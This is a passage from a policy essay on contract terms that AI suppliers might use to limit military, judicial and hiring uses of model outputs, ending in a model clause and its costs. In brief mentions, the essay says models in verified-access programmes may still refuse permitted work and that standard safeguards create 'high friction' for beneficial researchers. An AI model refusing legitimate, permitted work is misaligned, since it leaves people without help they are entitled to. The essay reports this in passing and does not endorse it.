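Rule A is unclear about the target list because ranking falls between analysis and action. Rule B clearly covers the list because it names that output, but it also covers the college students, who produce the same kind of list about places that don't exist. A drafter could exempt invented targets, though the supplier would have to trust the college's claim that its targets are invented.

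Rule B is harder to apply to the intercepted calls. If a man says he will be at a workshop on Thursday, the translation gives the location of a named person. On that reading, rule B applies to the army, but also to the defence lawyer and a great many ordinary conversations. A narrower reading covers only requests to find someone, which excludes the translation. This reading is easier to work with and still covers some dangerous tools, such as Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system. According to press reports that Blanchard and Bruun cite, the system uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target is at a given place. Rule A would probably allow the alert because it only describes where someone is.

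Rule C is hard to apply to outputs that come early in a chain. The commander who attacks the convoy relies on an intelligence file and may not know that a model produced the vehicle count in it. If relying on a file means relying on everything in it, rule C covers the strike, but staff then have to check nearly every line of every file. The reoffending score raises the same problem as the *Loomis* case, since a judge can always say that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

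A customer's reliance can also change while the software stays the same. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that the Israeli army used Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight before October 2023, but then changed its policy. One person told reporters that "we put everything into automated systems". If a supplier had investigated the army's reliance on the software in the summer of 2023, its findings would have been out of date by winter.

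Rules C and D differ most on job applications. Rule C separates a recruiter who rejects applicants without reading their applications from one who interviews everybody, which is the difference that matters to applicants. But both recruiters send the same requests, so the supplier can't apply Rule C. The supplier can apply Rule D to any customer that buys a hiring product, but it burdens both recruiters equally.

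Rule D does not cover the flood forecast because civil protection is not on its list. A drafter could add it, but officials would then have to finish their verification well before the rain started. Rule A treats the flood forecast and the reoffending score alike because both are predictions, but Probasco and colleagues give a good reason to treat them differently. Weather follows physical laws that scientists understand fairly well, and instruments measure it constantly, yet forecasts are reliable only for a week or so. Human behaviour is far more complex and harder to observe, and data about one group may not predict what another will do. The researchers recommend extra scrutiny for predictions that lack a basis in well-understood physics and directly applicable data.

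By that standard, the reoffending score needs more checking than the flood forecast. The forecast still needs some, because a model that works in one place can fail in another. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images, which might work in Houston but not in Germany.

Customers can also move an output from one tier to another by rewording it. Probasco and colleagues compare a system that reports a 90% chance of an uprising with one that reports how often unrest followed the same warning signs in the past, also 90%. They prefer the second wording because it gives commanders a better sense of the uncertainty. But it describes the past, so under rule A it would count as analysis. A supplier of reoffending scores could instead report that seven in ten people with records like the defendant's were arrested again. The judge would learn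 the same thing, so rule B should treat this as a score for a named person.

### The case for tiers

Rule A has practical advantages that the table understates. A new analyst can learn in a few minutes that the model may summarise and forecast but may not select or order anything. To follow rule C, she would have to know how her colleagues will use her work. People may also be more likely to remember a simple rule, and to follow it under pressure, than a more precise one.

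Rule A also takes little work to apply, because the supplier can usually classify a request by reading it. The supplier doesn't need to investigate the customer or find out who reads the answers, which protects privacy. Ordinary researchers can also work without proving their identity, such as a historian translating wartime letters or a student counting lorries in satellite images.

*Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood and colleagues, offers a more theoretical defence, arguing that people should debate particular systems and their uses because a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. It discusses intelligence processing separately from target nomination. One of its examples of intelligence processing is an audio tool that the American company Primer says can filter out music, pick out Russian speech, translate it and summarise it in a few bullet points. The main worry is that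 the tool might misunderstand a local expression and flag a harmless remark as suspicious.

Such a tool takes over some analytical work, but in their view it doesn't necessarily replace human judgment about whom to kill. A system that nominates targets may replace that judgment, by letting people hand over the decision on "who might live or die". This is a good reason to treat target nomination more strictly than translation.

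However, Wood and colleagues add in a footnote that both kinds of system can make exactly the same mistakes and only the significance of the output differs. They also say that the context of use usually matters more than the system. Their argument therefore supports rule B better than rule A. A drafter can use it to justify naming target nominations, but it doesn't show that a translation is harmless once an officer puts it in a target file.

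### What the public distinguishes

A rule is easier to defend if it matches distinctions that people already make. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each group ranged from decision support to full autonomy.

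In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses as more appropriate than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the system did more by itself, and it was lowest for a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Still, the average rating for that system fell below four, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Ratings varied much less across the three non-lethal uses.

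These results give rule A some support, since people object most when a machine both decides and kills. But they care about lethality as well as automation, and rule A ignores lethality. In the survey, using AI to find enemy supply routes in satellite images counted as non-lethal support, while using it to identify targets for air strikes counted as lethal support. A strict task rule could treat both as finding patterns in images.

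Respondents' general opinion of AI explained their answers better than moral opposition to lethal machines did. That opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined, though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. A company that restricts decision support therefore can't assume that most people demand the restriction. Jungherr and colleagues ran the survey in January 2026, before the Iran war and the strike on the school in Minab, so opinions may have changed. Public approval of a use also doesn't show that the use is safe.

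### Why lawyers distrust the label "decision support"

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the Israeli army's reported use of these systems since October 2023. It argues that they have become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Errors, cognitive biases and speed can each weaken oversight. If this is right, the human choice that is meant to separate analysis from harm may be a weak check.

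Speed is a particular concern because an army chooses it. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) points out that it is hard to see how such systems help an army obey the law if staff can't look closely at each target and the aim is to produce as many targets as possible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use lack of time as an excuse.

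None of this requires a ban on analysis. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) accepts that armies may use computer analysis to help identify objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, provided that in decisions the law assigns to people, outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement". This condition is essentially rule C, and an AI company would find it just as hard to apply.

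The legal criticism is about targeting, so it is weak evidence that rule A fails the historian or the student. A sensible policy could therefore keep the tiers as its default and make exceptions for the outputs and decisions that cause most of the problems.

### Verified access

Rule D works only if a supplier can check what customers say about themselves, and several companies now do this in a few sensitive fields. Microsoft lets any customer use its software to detect that a picture contains a face, but customers must register and pass vetting to identify whose face it is. It bars American police departments from using the face recognition services. Microsoft's *Limited Access features* says that customers of its video software may use face identification only for the purposes they selected when they registered.

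Microsoft combines a rule about outputs with rules about users and purposes. This works fairly well because detecting a face and identifying it are separate functions, so the software can restrict identification while leaving detection open. A language model is harder to divide this way when it summarises, forecasts and ranks in the same chat window.

AI companies have gone furthest with verified access in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would open its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and would give the best-verified customers a model that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying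 who gets access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks and similar work | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
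| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

Applicants for the Red Team level need evidence that Anthropic can check, such as an accreditation or credit for discovering a software flaw. A small testing firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work, so an honest firm founded six months ago may have to wait. Approved customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and the model may still refuse some permitted work.

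Most of the six cases lack proofs like these. No register lists the employers that read every application, and no certificate shows that a judge ignores a score. An army can easily prove its identity, but the Unit 8200 case showed that this achieves little by itself. Verification is good at keeping dangerous tools away from strangers, but much less good at making known customers use them carefully.

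Integrators weaken verification further. OpenAI acknowledges that it may know less about the user and their purpose when a request comes through another company's platform. Anthropic requires a separate approval before a verified firm can use the programme's extra access to serve its own customers. It accepts services in which the firm's staff review everything the customer receives, and some defensive products in which the customer can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Under a similar rule for targeting, an integrator could not offer a product like Maven, in which officers type their own questions.

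### A model clause

A drafter could combine the four rules as follows, using the definition of a serious decision given with rule C:

> 1. You may use the model for analysis and prediction under our ordinary terms, except where this clause says otherwise.
> 2. You need our approval before you use an output (a) to propose, add or rank a target for attack, (b) to locate or track a named person without their consent, (c) to score or rank named people for a serious decision, or (d) as a main basis for any other serious decision.
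> 3. An output is a main basis for a decision if the decision-maker has not examined the output's source material.
> 4. To get approval, you must tell us who will use the outputs and for which decisions, and let us verify this.
> 5. Before anyone acts on such an output, a qualified person must check it against evidence the model did not produce. If you can still reverse a wrong decision, that person may instead check a random sample of a size we agree with you.
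> 6. If you learn of a use we have not approved, you must stop it and tell us within a day.
> 7. If you supply outputs to others, you must hold them to these terms.

The default comes from rule A, the list of outputs from rule B, and the approval process from rule D. Paragraph 3 turns rule C into something a customer can record. Nobody can observe a recruiter's thoughts, but an employer's software can record whether she opened the application.

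Suppose an army buys translation through an integrator and translates 10,000 intercepted calls a day. The ordinary terms allow this. But before an officer uses a translation to add a workshop to a target list, the army needs approval for that use, and a linguist must listen to the recording. If officers use 20 calls a day this way and each check takes ten minutes, the linguists need a little over three hours a day, a tiny fraction of the time they would need to check all 10,000. A linguist who heard the two cousins talking about a car would probably realise that the "battery" was not artillery.

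The integrator can build this check into its product, so that the software copies a translation into a target file only after a linguist has signed it.

The defence lawyer stays under the ordinary terms if she uses translations only to choose which calls to listen to. She needs approval if she advises a client to plead guilty because of a translation that nobody has compared with the recording. Checking the translation against the recording would protect her client, but many lawyers would object to telling an AI company how they run a case. A drafter could give licensed professionals approval in advance, on condition that they do this check.

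**Job applications.** An employer receives 400 applications, and a recruiter reads the model's summary of each. She opens 60 of the files and rejects the other 340 applicants without reading theirs. The summary is a main basis for those 340 rejections, so the employer needs approval and a check. Reading all 340 files at three minutes each would take 17 hours, while reading a random sample of 60 would take three. The employer can still reverse a mistake if it checks the files before it fills the job.

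If the sample contains no serious mistakes, the employer can be 95% confident that the summaries misrepresented no more than 15 of the 340 people. Some people could still be misrepresented, but the clause protects them more than Anthropic's current policy, which exempts internal summaries. The recruiter who interviews everyone needs no approval.

### What the clause would cost

Customers would have to answer more questions, and the supplier would have to read the answers. If 2,000 business customers each needed two hours of a reviewer's time, the supplier would need more than two full-time reviewers for a year. Anthropic's delays with its Red Team applications suggest that demand can exceed what a company planned for. Reviewing would also continue after approval, because customers change their products and staff.

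The supplier would refuse more people, including some it should have helped. A human rights group that follows a militia commander's movements would need approval to track a named person, and its application might look much like a spy agency's. OpenAI already faces this problem in biology. Its *Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to show their identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, which is hard for someone without an institution. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Someone looking for a missing girl can't wait two weeks, so the supplier would also need an emergency procedure.

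Disputes over heavy reliance would also remain. A recruiter could open each application for four seconds and say that she had examined it. The supplier could ask for the records and, borrowing the knowledge standard from export law, act on a high probability of a breach. But the supplier would be judging a customer that pays it, so the contract should name an outside arbitrator, which would add to the cost. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends an officer responsible for documenting system flaws and users' mistakes, and in the armed forces that kind of officer could keep the records.

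The clause also conflicts with any-lawful-use terms. It would require the Pentagon to get a company's approval before using a model to rank targets, and the Pentagon has already rejected two much narrower limits from Anthropic. A supplier that insisted on the clause would probably lose the contract to a competitor that did not.
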